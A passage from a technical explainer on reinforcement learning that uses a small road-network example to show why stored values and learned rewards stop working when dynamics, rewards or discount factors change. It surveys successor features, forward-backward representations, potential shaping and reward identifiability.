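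A standard identity expresses the learner's shortfall in reward as a sum, over the states the learner visits, of the difference between the expert's Q-value for the expert's action and for the learner's action. The learner therefore doesn't need to match the expert's actions, only their Q-values. It also needs to know what the expert would do in the states the learner visits, which offline data may not cover.

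Their algorithm, OVI, builds a policy one time step at a time. For the first step, the learner collects starting states and asks the expert for an action in each. It then alternates between picking the Q in its class under which the expert looks best compared with the current policy, and shifting the policy towards actions with high Q. When the policy for that step is good enough, the learner uses it to reach the states of the second step and repeats the procedure there. The number of questions to the expert grows with the logarithm of the size of the value class and does not depend on the size of the policy class. It grows faster with the number of time steps than it does for methods that copy the policy, and Viano and colleagues leave open whether this can be avoided.

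In four simple control tasks, the expert was a network with 64 units per layer, and the learners had between 2 and 64. Behavioural cloning and its interactive counterpart, DAgger, did well with 64 units, but their scores fell as the networks shrank. OVI, tested in a simplified version that uses one policy for all time steps, performed well even with 2 units. In a separate artificial problem, OVI's reward approached the expert's faster than DAgger's did, although OVI's trajectories never came to resemble the expert's.

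Without interaction, the advantage disappears. Viano and colleagues prove that there are problems with two time steps and only two candidate value functions, one of them correct, in which any offline learner needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states. Learners that derive their policy from values, such as IQ-Learn, can fall short of the expert by a constant amount even with unlimited data. Suppose that the roads from A to B and from A to C were equally good and the expert always went to B. A learner that goes by values would choose C half the time and arrive in a town that the demonstrations don't cover, whereas a behavioural cloner would go to B. The difficulty goes away if the expert's trajectories cover the state space well, but Viano and colleagues do not consider that condition easy to satisfy in practice.

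The result on rewards bears most directly on the choice between storing r and storing values. Suppose the learner's class contains only the true reward function, but the learner doesn't know the dynamics. In some problems with two time steps, it still needs a number of interactions proportional to the number of states. The reward identifies the good states, but not the actions that lead to them. The expert's Q contains that information, so a class of candidate Q functions can be enough where the correct reward is not.

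This theorem does not apply when the dynamics are known. They are known when a language model writes an answer, because the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token. Even so, finding the best answer under a known reward means searching over every possible sequence of tokens, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with length. With step-by-step values, the learner can instead choose one token at a time. In theory, OVI avoids the exponential search, provided that the learner can represent the expert's values and can query the expert as it learns. Viano and colleagues have not yet tested OVI on a language model.

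## Why stored values fail when the problem changes, and what repairs them

An agent that stores values avoids planning only as long as its problem stays the same. If a road closes, or a payoff or the discount factor changes, some of the stored values become wrong, and the agent can't tell which from the values alone. Most proposed repairs store more information than one number per action, and each works for only some kinds of change.

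### What a value combines

The values in the five-town network depend on the reward, the map, the discount factor and what the driver will do later. V(A) is 9 only if the driver takes the road to B, and would be 8.55 if the driver tossed a coin at A.

The driver can't recover these ingredients from the total. A reward of 9 on the road from C to D, with no reward at G, would also make V(C) equal to 9. So when one ingredient changes, a driver who has kept only the total doesn't know how much to correct it.

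### A diverted road and a toll

Suppose roadworks divert the road out of B so that it leads back to A. The reward function doesn't change. A driver with the old Q compares 9 with 8.1 at A, goes to B, returns to A and compares the same two numbers again, so the driver never reaches G and earns 0. Storing V instead of Q doesn't help, even if the driver looks one step ahead on the new map, because the lookahead at A uses the old V(B) of 10.

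A driver who stored the reward can plan again on the new map. V(D) is still 10 and V(C) is still 9, so the road from A to C is worth 8.1. The road to B now only leads back to A two steps later, so it is worth 0.81 × V(A). That is less than V(A), so it can't be the best choice, and the driver goes through C and earns 8.1.

If the road is restored and the step from B to G has a toll of 4, the short route is worth 0.9 × (10 − 4) = 5.4, and the long route is still worth 8.1. A driver who uses the old values takes the short route and earns 5.4.

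| | Original problem | Diverted road | Toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| V(A) | 9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| V(B) | 10 | 7.29 | 6 |
| V(C) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| V(D) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Q of the road from A to B | 9 | 6.56 | 5.4 |
| Q of the road from A to C | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Earned from A with the original values | 9 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Earned from A after planning again | 9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The toll makes a stored reward function out of date too, but only one entry needs correcting, and planning then works out the consequences. In a table of Q, the toll changes the entry for the tolled road and can change the entry for any road that leads towards it. With the toll, the best route also depends on the discount factor γ. The short route is now worth 6γ and the long one 10γ², so the long route is better only if γ is above 0.6. A driver who planned with a γ of 0.9 and then became much less patient would again have the wrong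 values.

The driver who plans has to know about the change. They would also go to B and loop if they planned with the old map.

Psychologists have long used these two kinds of change to test whether animals plan. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes grid versions of Tolman's maze experiments. In the detour task, an agent learns the shortest path to a reward, and then a barrier blocks the path. In the latent learning task, it explores an empty maze and then learns where someone has put a reward. An agent that plans can choose correctly on its first attempt after either change. An agent with stored values must first travel from the starting point to the changed place, whatever its learning rate.

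### Features for values and features for rewards

Most realistic problems have too many states to list in a table, so a learner has to describe its values or its reward with a limited set of features. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, objected to OptV, Dvijotham and Todorov's method of learning the value function first, because good features for values are "difficult to construct and are not portable across domains". They made this claim in their review of earlier work and didn't argue for it, but the road network illustrates a possible reason. The reward feature "enters G" means the same thing on any map, while a useful value feature has to reflect how far away the goal is, which depends on where the roads go.

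Their own method learns a reward without a planning loop. It uses only the shape of the reward close to the expert's path. Let g be the gradient of the path's total reward with respect to the expert's actions, and H the matrix of second derivatives. The method looks for the reward that maximises, apart from a constant,

½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |−H|

The first term is highest when g is zero, meaning that no tiny change to the actions would improve the path. The second term is higher when the total reward falls steeply on every side of the path. The expert's path therefore only needs a higher total reward than the paths close to it, so the method can still learn from a driver who takes every bend well but picks a poor route.

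Levine and Koltun compared this method with OptV on two main tasks. In planar navigation, the reward has a peak in the centre of the plane and four pits around it. In the other, a simulated robot arm earns a similar reward based on the position of its tip. The reward learners received 25 evenly spaced bumps as features, which suited the true reward well. OptV adapted its own value features to the data. It also received the true penalty on large actions, because it can't learn rewards that depend on the action.

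Levine and Koltun scored each learned reward from 32 random starting states outside the training set. From each state, they computed the best path under the learned reward and measured how much less true reward it earned than the best possible path. In planar navigation, OptV had difficulty in parts of the plane that the demonstrations did not cover. Levine and Koltun attributed this to value features imposing no meaningful structure on the reward. On a two-link arm, whose state has four dimensions, OptV could not generalise usefully. Its running time grew exponentially with the number of links because it had to divide the possible actions into a grid.

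In these tests, the dynamics of the plane and the arm were the same in training and testing. Levine and Koltun also scored OptV on the reward derived from its values, and planned afresh with that reward, so no agent had to act on a stored value function in a changed problem. The tests show that the rewards OptV recovered were unreliable in unseen states, but they aren't evidence about whether stored values transfer to new problems. The results also depended a good deal on the reward features. When the features gave only the coordinates of the arm's tip, the linear version of Levine and Koltun's own method failed as well, and only a nonlinear version learned the reward.

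Two years earlier, Dvijotham and Todorov had partly answered this objection by pointing out that a reward learner also needs value features for its planner. They concluded that choosing features is harder for reward learners because they need two sets.

This answer is weaker against Levine and Koltun's method, which doesn't plan while it learns, although acting on the learned reward in a large problem still requires a planner. The answer also doesn't address portability. A reward learner can discard its planner's value features when the problem changes, because what it learned from the expert is in the reward. OptV would first have to turn its values into a cost and fit cost features to it, because its value features hold what it learned from the expert. Dvijotham and Todorov had suggested this conversion for other reasons.

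### Successor features

A value function could remain useful after the reward changes if it stored the reward separately. Dayan's successor representation, proposed in 1993, does this by storing M(s, s′), the expected discounted number of future visits to each state s′ for an agent that starts in s and follows a given policy. For a reward that depends on the state, V(s) is the sum of M(s, s′) · r(s′) over all s′. When the reward changes, the agent keeps M and recomputes V with the new r. The drawback is that M requires N² numbers for N states, or about 268 million for a grid of 128 by 128 cells.

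*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* reduces the size by counting features instead of states. For a reward that is linear in features φ of each step, with weights w, the agent stores successor features ψ(s, a). These are the discounted totals that IRL researchers call feature expectations, computed separately for each state and first action. The value of an action is then

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

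The vector ψ satisfies a Bellman equation with φ in place of the reward, so any method that learns values can learn ψ. Learning w is easier, because predicting observed rewards from features is ordinary regression.

For the road network, take the two features "enters G" and "uses the road from B to G". At A, the road to B has ψ = (0.9, 0.9) and the road to C has ψ = (0.81, 0). The original weights are (10, 0), which give 9 and 8.1. With the toll the weights become (10, −4):

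road to B: 0.9 × 10 − 0.9 × 4 = 5.4

road to C: 0.81 × 10 − 0 × 4 = 8.1

The driver now turns towards C without any planning. This works because someone chose a suitable feature in advance. A toll on the road from C to D has no feature of its own, so no weights can express it. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) proves that some performance guarantees hold even for rewards that the features can't express.

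Successor features still depend on one particular way of behaving later on. Suppose the map had another town, E, with a road to A and a road to a market, where the trip ends and the driver is paid 6. Before the toll, the road from E to A was worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the driver was right to take it. After the toll, the stored ψ at E is still based on continuing through B, so it gives the road to A a value of 0.9 × 5.4 = 4.86, and the driver goes to the market instead. But a driver who went to A would turn towards C there, and the trip would be worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, which is more than the market pays.

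*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* deals with this by storing ψ for several policies. For a new reward, the agent computes the Q of each action under each stored policy and takes the action with the highest Q, a method called generalised policy improvement. If the driver had already learned to make deliveries to D, that policy would go through C, and its ψ would give the road from E to A the correct value of 7.29.

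The resulting policy is at least as good as every policy in the store. If the stored Q-values are wrong by up to ε, it can fall short of them by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). A second theorem limits the shortfall from the optimum:

shortfall ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · ( φmax · distance from w to the nearest stored task's weights + ε )

where φmax is the length of the longest feature vector. For the toll, with only the original task in store and no errors, the limit comes to about 113, although no route from A is worth more than 9. The theorem is informative only when the new task is much closer than this to an old one.

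In practice the method did better than the bound suggests. In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms, collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones on the way to a goal. The rewards for the three classes of object changed every 20,000 steps, giving 250 tasks. An earlier method that reused old policies roughly doubled the average return of ordinary Q-learning, and successor features more than doubled the return of that earlier method. In another experiment, a simulated arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions and became better at reaching the other 8 as well. The dynamics stayed the same throughout both experiments.

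People show a similar pattern. In the experiments that *Predictive representations* (2024) reviews, they adapted well when rewards changed but significantly worse when transitions changed. They also did worse when a new reward required different behaviour later, as in the example of town E. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) simulates that last failure. An agent with a successor representation ignored a large new reward in one corner of a maze because its old policy rarely went there. The researchers who ran the human experiments concluded that people combine planning with stored predictions.

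### Successor features under new dynamics

Successor features don't help when the road is diverted. The driver's ψ for the road to B is still (0.9, 0.9) and the weights are still (10, 0), so the driver goes round in circles as before. For a driver who always turns towards B, the correct ψ is now (0, 0), because this driver never reaches G.

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* notes that an agent has to relearn only ψ when the dynamics change and only w when the reward changes, but ψ is the harder of the two to relearn. In an experiment with a relocated barrier, *Uncertainty-aware transfer across tasks using hybrid model-based successor feature reinforcement learning* (2023) found that agents which learn successor features from individual steps could not update them in states that the change did not directly affect. A hybrid agent that also learned the dynamics could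 recompute ψ, and it learned the new task from fewer samples than it had needed for the original task. It also kept an advantage of successor features, because it could compute the values for a given reward with a single product instead of value iteration. However, recomputing ψ from the learned dynamics is a form of planning, which stored values were supposed to avoid.

*A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (2021) learns new successor features for the changed environment and uses the old ones to speed up learning. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) addresses dynamics that change continuously. In that setting, the learned features φ have to change along with the successor features ψ, and learning either can interfere with learning the other.

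### Values that take the dynamics as an input

Another approach is to learn how values depend on the dynamics. *Fast Adaptation to New Environments via Policy-Dynamics Value Functions* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) trains a function W(s, π, d) that predicts the total reward of policy π from state s under dynamics d. The agent can then compare policies in an environment where it has never tried them.

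The training starts with ordinary reinforcement learning in a set of environments that differ only in their dynamics. Raileanu and colleagues save each policy at several stages, so that the collection includes poor ones, and run every policy in every environment. One network then learns to compress a handful of transitions into a vector z_d that helps to predict the next state. Another compresses the states and actions of a whole episode into a vector z_π that helps to predict the policy's actions. Finally, W learns to predict the return from these vectors. Its form is

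W = z_πᵀ · A(s₀, z_d) · z_π

where A is a matrix that a network computes from the starting state s₀ and the dynamics. With z_π restricted to length 1, standard linear algebra gives the z_π with the highest predicted return, so the agent doesn't need to search. In a new environment, it acts for at most four steps, computes z_d from what happened, finds the best z_π, and follows the corresponding policy for the rest of the episode.

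Raileanu and colleagues tested this on a spaceship that electric charges push off course, a swimming robot in a current, and a four-legged robot in wind. In each case a single angle set the dynamics, and they trained on angles from three quarters of the circle and tested on the rest. In a fourth test, the legged robot had new limb lengths. Their method outperformed the alternatives, including a single policy that received z_d as an input, in most of the test environments. In some, particularly those with the spaceship and the swimmer, it did about as well as policies trained directly in the test environment.

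All the environments shared one reward, and Raileanu and colleagues leave varying it to future work. So the method handles changes in dynamics, which successor features can't, but unlike them it doesn't handle changes in reward. It also needs training environments that resemble the new one, and the change must show up early. Four steps are enough to measure wind, which affects every step, but they would not reveal a closed road fifty junctions away.

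### Zero-shot reinforcement learning

Since 2021, researchers have extended successor features into agents that accept any reward at test time. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines zero-shot reinforcement learning as acting optimally for such a reward without further training or planning. The leading method, Touati and Ollivier's forward-backward representation, trains on transitions without rewards.

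It starts from the discounted visits M(s, a, s′) that a policy will pay to s′ after taking a in s, and approximates them by a product of two learned vectors:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) · ρ(s′)

Here ρ(s′) is the frequency of s′ in the training data, and z is a vector that labels a policy. The Q of a reward r is the sum of M(s, a, s′) · r(s′) over all s′. Inserting the approximation gives

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · ( the average of r(s′) B(s′) over the data )

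Training makes the policy labelled z choose the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. So for a new reward, the agent computes the average in brackets, uses it as z, and immediately has a policy. Unlike the reward vector in ordinary successor features, z both describes the reward and selects later behaviour to match it. The policy is optimal if the vectors are accurate and training covered that kind of z.

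*BFM-Zero* (2025) trained a forward-backward model that controls a real Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Without further training, the robot can imitate a motion, reach a target pose or optimise a given reward. The results are often suboptimal, but *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) improved the performance of four zero-shot methods by 10 to 40% by searching for a better z over a few tens of episodes. The original forward-backward method optimises only sums of rewards and in practice gives deterministic policies, so it can't pursue a goal such as exploring widely. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) extends the method to such goals.

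"Any reward" still means any reward in the same environment. The formal definition in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fixes the transition law and changes only the reward at test time. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when the transition law changes too, by training a forward-backward model on grids whose walls and doors differed between layouts. When the model was trained on one layout, most labels z gave the same, correct move in a given state. When it was trained on a mix of layouts, it averaged the futures that follow from the same state, and its policy was poor even in the layouts it had trained on.

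Their repair resembles that of Raileanu and colleagues. In Belief-FB, a network uses a short record of transitions from the current environment to compute a vector h that identifies the dynamics, and F takes h as an additional input. A refinement, Rotation-FB, keeps the policies for different environments apart by using training labels z for each environment that all lie close to its h. They tested both methods in randomly generated mazes (PointMass) and on a legged robot in winds from various directions (AntWind).

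| Method | PointMass, seen mazes | PointMass, new mazes | AntWind, seen winds | AntWind, new winds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward | 0.20 | 0.10 | 390 | 250 |
| Forward-backward with the environment's label | 0.92 | 0.08 | 780 | 50 |
| Belief-FB | 0.76 | 0.45 | 680 | 550 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.88 | 0.55 | 740 | 640 |

In the second row, an agent that receives the exact label of each training environment does best in those environments and worst in new ones, because it can't infer anything from a label it hasn't seen. Rotation-FB handles new dynamics much better, but its performance drops more in new mazes than in new winds. This makes sense because a new wind direction lies between directions the agent has trained on, while a new maze can differ from all the old ones.

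The agent also needs a record of random exploration in the new environment, and results were poor when this record was shorter than a full episode of 100 steps. Bobrin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a narrow set of changes and that random exploration may not be enough in more complex environments. *BFM-Zero* similarly varies the simulator's dynamics at random during training, and lets the model use recent history, to prepare the robot for the real world. These methods use experience of many similar environments instead of planning in the new one. An agent with a correct reward and a planner can do without that experience if it knows the new dynamics.

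### Old values as a starting point

An agent can still save time by starting from outdated values and correcting them. After the diversion, the values of C and D are still right. Value iteration finds the new values in three sweeps if it starts from the old ones, and in four if it starts from zero. In larger problems the saving can be considerable. Suppose that γ is 0.99, values go up to 100 and the results must be accurate to within 0.1. Starting from zero takes up to 688 sweeps, but if the change has moved no value by more than 1, starting from the old values takes at most 230. The planner still needs the reward, so this is an argument for storing both the values and the reward.

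An agent without a planner can also recover by continuing to learn. Suppose that after each step the driver replaces the Q of the road just taken with that road's reward plus 0.9 times the best Q at the next town. On the first loop through B, the Q of the diverted road falls from 10 to 8.1. On the second loop, the Q of the road from A to B falls to 7.29, and the driver then turns towards C. In a larger network, the correction would have to travel back through many more junctions.

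For neural networks, the evidence on this is mixed. In *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Satija and Pineau (2018) took agents trained with A3C, which learns a policy and a value function together, and continued their training in a changed environment. They compared these agents with new ones trained from scratch on the same number of samples. When they made the simulated robots' joints denser and more damped, the pre-trained agents scored higher than the new ones, with 50.9 against 48.8 on a swimming robot and 50 against 35.2 on a four-legged one. When they reversed the sign of the reward, so that lower scores were better, pre-training helped the four-legged robot (−11.8 against 2.2) but hurt the swimmer (0.6 against −4.6).

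Zhang and colleagues did far better by transferring a learned description of the state and relearning only what had changed. Their method scored 793 on the four-legged robot under the new dynamics. Part of the gap arises because A3C performed poorly on these robots even without a change. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* also says that performance commonly drops at the start of fine-tuning, as the agent unlearns some of what it knew, before it improves.

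### Recovering the dynamics from the values

Since the dynamics went into the values, it may be possible to get them out again. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, rearranges the Bellman equation for problems in which each action always leads to the same next state s′:

V(s′) = ( Q(s, a) − r(s, a) ) / γ

The agent computes the right-hand side and looks for the state with that value. This procedure recovers the dynamics from Q and the reward, whereas the inverse Bellman step in IQ-Learn recovers the reward from Q and the dynamics.

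The agent must know the reward and the discount factor, and no two states may have the same value. The road network violates the last condition. For the road from A to B, the formula gives 9 / 0.9 = 10, which is the value of both B and D. For the road from A to C it gives 9, the value of both A and C. The driver can identify only the roads that lead to G.

Adamczyk suggests combining the values of several tasks, because states that tie in one task may differ in another. In the road network, adding the toll gives A, B, C, D and G the values 8.1, 6, 9, 10 and 0, which are all different, so the driver can reconstruct the whole map. If the values of any two states differ by more than δ, the agent can find the right next state as long as its errors are below δ / (2/γ + 2), which is about 0.21 here. In Adamczyk's small tabular test, accurate values gave the correct next state for every state and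 action.

The old map that the driver recovers this way is enough for planning with a new reward on the same roads. To handle the diverted road, the driver would also have to learn that the road from B now leads to A, change that entry in the map, and plan again with the reward.

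## Why a learned reward can also depend on the dynamics

The driver who stored the rule "10 for entering G" could plan again after the diversion. A driver who inferred a reward by watching an expert may not have learned this rule, because some of the rewards that explain the expert's behavior include long-run values, which depend on the old map. Planning with such a reward on a new map can fail in the same way as acting on old values.

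### Potential shaping

The best-known family of rewards with the same optimal behaviour comes from attempts to speed up reinforcement learning. Reward shaping adds small rewards for progress, but these can change which policy is optimal. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent learning to ride a bicycle for driving towards a goal, but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point (recounted in Klassen's 2016 lecture, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

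Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found additions to the reward that never change the optimal policies. For each step from s to s′, the addition is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ, called the potential, can be any function of the state. If the problem has an end, Φ must be 0 there.

The proof follows a single trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and adds up the discounted extra rewards:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

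In the discounted sum of the shaping rewards, γΦ(s₁) is added once and subtracted once, as is γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains, and the first term shrinks to zero as n grows. The shaping rewards therefore total −Φ(s₀) on every trajectory from s₀, so they don't change how any two policies compare, whether or not either is optimal. The same is true of soft policies, because shaping doesn't change the entropy bonus.

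The same sum shows that shaping lowers V(s) and every Q(s, a) by Φ(s), so the advantages don't change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, potential shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies when the dynamics are unknown.

If the potential Φ equals V, every state has value zero under the shaped reward, and in a deterministic problem the shaped reward for each step is its advantage. An agent can then find the best action without lookahead, by comparing immediate rewards. Klassen remarks that this would make learning easy. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with a shaped reward makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential as its initial Q-values. So a shaped reward saves computation and can go out of date for the same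 reasons that stored values do.

### What one environment leaves undetermined

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards explain a soft expert in a single environment. Suppose that the learner knows the dynamics and has watched for so long that it also knows the probability π(a | s) of every action. Pick any function v of the state, however arbitrary, and define

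r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summed over all next states s′

Under this reward, the expert's policy is the optimal soft policy and v is its value function. No other reward that depends on the state and action has both properties.

We can check this with the soft Bellman equation. If v is the value function, then Q(s, a) is r(s, a) plus γ times the average of v(s′), which equals log π(a | s) + v(s). The soft value of s is the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s, a) over all actions. Because the probabilities π(a | s) sum to 1, this equals v(s), so v satisfies the equation. The soft advantage, Q − v, is log π(a | s), so the soft-optimal policy is the expert's policy.

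In the road network, the soft driver takes the road to B with probability 0.71 and the road to C with probability 0.29. The logarithms are −0.34 and −1.24. Three choices of v give three rewards:

| Road | v = the true soft values | v = 0 everywhere | v = 50 at D, 0 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| A to C | 0 | −1.24 | −1.24 |
| B to G | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C to D | 0 | 0 | −45 |
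| D to G | 10 | 0 | 50 |

All three produce the same driver. With v = 0, the reward contains no information about the goal. With v = 50 at D, the reward is −45 for driving to D and +50 for leaving, and the two cancel after discounting.

Cao and colleagues explain the amount of freedom by counting. With N states and M actions, a reward has N × M entries. The policy gives only N × (M − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves N free numbers, one for each state's value. The road network has five roads and one independent probability, so v(A), v(B), v(C) and v(D) are free. We can infer from behaviour how an action's immediate reward and its later consequences add up, but any split between the two is possible.

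A strictly optimal expert reveals even less. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that any function can again serve as the value function, and that the actions the expert avoids can be worth less than it by any amount. The size of the driver's preference for B is then unknown as well.

A learner can always add a rule that selects one reward from the many consistent with the expert's behavior. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a unique choice by least squares, weighting each step by how often the expert takes it. But both the weights and the set of candidate rewards depend on the training environment, so there is no reason to expect the selected reward to be the expert's.

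Some practical algorithms end up with the reward for v = 0. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) studied methods that, like GAIL, derive a reward from a classifier that recognises the expert's steps. They gave the classifier the form exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)), where π is the learner's current policy. At convergence, f(s, a) equals log π(a | s), the soft advantage. They call this reward "entangled" because the reward for each action depends on what the optimal policy does in the training environment. In several of their experiments, it simply encouraged the agent to copy the expert's old policy after the environment had changed.

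### The diverted road with a learned reward

The ordinary advantage can serve as the learned reward, stored by state and action. It is −0.9 for choosing the road to C at A, and 0 for every other road. This reward explains the expert perfectly. The route through B scores 0 and the route through C scores −0.9, so a soft driver still picks B with probability 0.71.

Suppose the same roadworks divert the road out of B back to A. The driver replans with the new map and the stored reward. Looping between A and B forever scores 0, because both roads have a stored reward of 0, while going through C to G scores −0.9. The driver therefore loops and never reaches G. This driver makes the same mistake as the driver with old Q-values, despite having a reward, a correct map and a planner.

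Suppose instead that the driver stores the same shaping as a formula which includes the observed next town:

reward for a step from s to s′ = (10 if s′ is G, otherwise 0) + 0.9 V(s′) − V(s)

Here V stands for the old values, which are 9 at A and C, 10 at B and D, and 0 at G. On the old map, the formula's result matches the table for every road. On the new map, it gives 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9 for the diverted road.

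| | Stored by state and action | Stored as a formula with the next town | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diverted road, B to A | 0 | −1.9 | 0 |
| A to C | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| C to D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D to G | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total for looping forever | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| Total for the route through C | −0.9 | −0.9 | 8.1 |

With the formula, looping earns a reward of −1.9 on every second step, for a discounted total of −9. The route through C still totals −0.9, so the driver correctly chooses it. Both totals are 9 below the true ones, as the telescoping sum implies for a start at A, where the potential is 9.

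Whether a shaped reward transfers depends on how the learner stores it. The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell holds on every map, but only if the shaping at each step uses the potential of the town where the driver actually arrives. If a road changes, a table of rewards by state and action still uses the potential of the town where that road used to lead. In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) write this shaping term for deterministic problems as γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s), where T is the old transition function. They point out that a neural network given only s and a can learn to predict the next state internally, and so produce a shaped reward without being given the dynamics.

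Even a reward without shaping can fail if the driver stores it this way. "10 for entering G" becomes "10 for taking the road out of B" and "10 for taking the road out of D". After the diversion, a driver with this table would count a reward of 10 on every lap without entering G, and would value the loop at 47.

The formula with the next town has its own weakness, because it contains the old discount factor. If the driver's γ falls from 0.9 to 0.3 while the formula keeps 0.9, the potentials no longer cancel. On the diverted map, looping then scores −0.63 and the route through C still scores −0.9, so the driver loops, even though the true reward favours the route through C for any γ above zero.

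Luo and colleagues describe another problem with rewards from adversarial training, which can occur even when the dynamics stay the same. The classifier trains against a learner that keeps improving, and it gradually loses the ability to recognise the poor behaviour of early versions. The final classifier can therefore give misleading rewards to a new agent that starts from scratch, since that agent also behaves poorly at first.

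### Transitions the expert never made

The formula gave a sensible penalty for the step from B to A because the driver applied one function V to every pair of towns. A learner that fits a separate number to each combination of state, action and next state has no data about that step. It could assign +5 to the diverted road and still explain every trip on the old map.

Skalse and colleagues treat this as part of a larger ambiguity, which they call S′-redistribution. Planning uses only the average reward of an action over its possible next states, so a learner can move reward between those states without changing behaviour, as long as the average stays the same. Suppose an icy road from A takes the driver to B or C with equal probability. A reward of 5 for arriving at B and −5 for arriving at C averages zero, so a learner cannot distinguish it from no reward using demonstrations. When the ice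 melts and the road always leads to B, the same function gives a reward of 5 on every trip.

Soft behaviour provably determines the reward only up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Knowing the expert's Q-function completely would remove the ambiguity from shaping but not from S′-redistribution. A further theorem applies to any old dynamics, new dynamics and true reward. For every state and action whose transition probabilities differ between the two dynamics, some reward fits the old data perfectly and has whatever average we choose under the new dynamics.

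For one action, the learner must choose a number for each next state so that their average under the old transition probabilities is correct. We also want their average under the new probabilities to equal some other value. These two linear equations always have a solution, because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. If the dynamics differ in enough states, the data essentially do not constrain the reward in the new environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the same construction to give the advantages under the new dynamics arbitrary values.

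The theorem concerns only what the data guarantee, so a particular algorithm may still learn a sensible reward if its designers built in a preference for simple functions. The theorem also requires rewards that depend on the next state. For rewards of the form r(s, a), S′-redistribution changes nothing and only shaping remains. But the reward that failed on the diverted road was a table by state and action, so leaving out the next state doesn't by itself avoid the problem.

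### A subspace that moves with the dynamics

For rewards r(s, a) and a soft expert, the remaining freedom has a simple geometric description, which *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses. Write the reward as a vector with one entry for each pair of state and action. Let E be the operator that copies v(s) to every action in s, and let P be the operator that replaces v by its average over the next states. The expert's behaviour fixes the reward only up to the subspace

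U = im(E − γP)

where "im" stands for the image, the set of all vectors v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) that some function v can generate. U has as many dimensions as there are states.

If each state-action pair is a feature, a policy's feature expectations also form a vector, and the policy's total reward is the dot product of that vector and the reward vector. Every vector in U is perpendicular to the difference between any two policies' feature expectations, so adding such a vector to the reward vector changes every policy's total by the same amount. With the roads in the order of the earlier tables, the route through B has feature expectations (1, 0, 0.9, 0, 0) and the route through C has (0, 1, 0, 0.9, 0.81). The old values V generate the vector (0, 0.9, 10, 0, 10) in U, and its dot product with either route's vector is 9.

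The subspace U is defined using P, so it changes when the dynamics change. On the diverted map, V generates (0, 0.9, 1.9, 0, 10) instead of the original vector, and no other function generates the original vector either. Subtracting that vector from a reward, which was harmless on the old map, is therefore no longer harmless.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a result that a learner must determine the reward up to a single constant for it to transfer exactly to every transition law in a region that allows small changes in all directions. Demonstrations from one environment leave one unknown number per state. Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can remove the extra unknowns. Adding demonstrations from a second environment that differs enough from the first can also remove them, under conditions that *Identifiability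 and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines.

Small changes in the dynamics do less harm than the diverted road example suggests. If roadworks sent only one driver in a hundred back to A, the correct average for the shaped reward at B would be −0.019 instead of 0, a difference far too small to affect the choice at A. Going to B remains the better choice until the roadworks divert about 37% of trips. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a guarantee of this kind for a single expert and local changes in the transition law. The guarantee assumes bounded rewards that depend only on the state and action, while the theorem of Skalse and colleagues allows rewards of any size that depend on the next state, so the two results are consistent.

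### The same problem in economics

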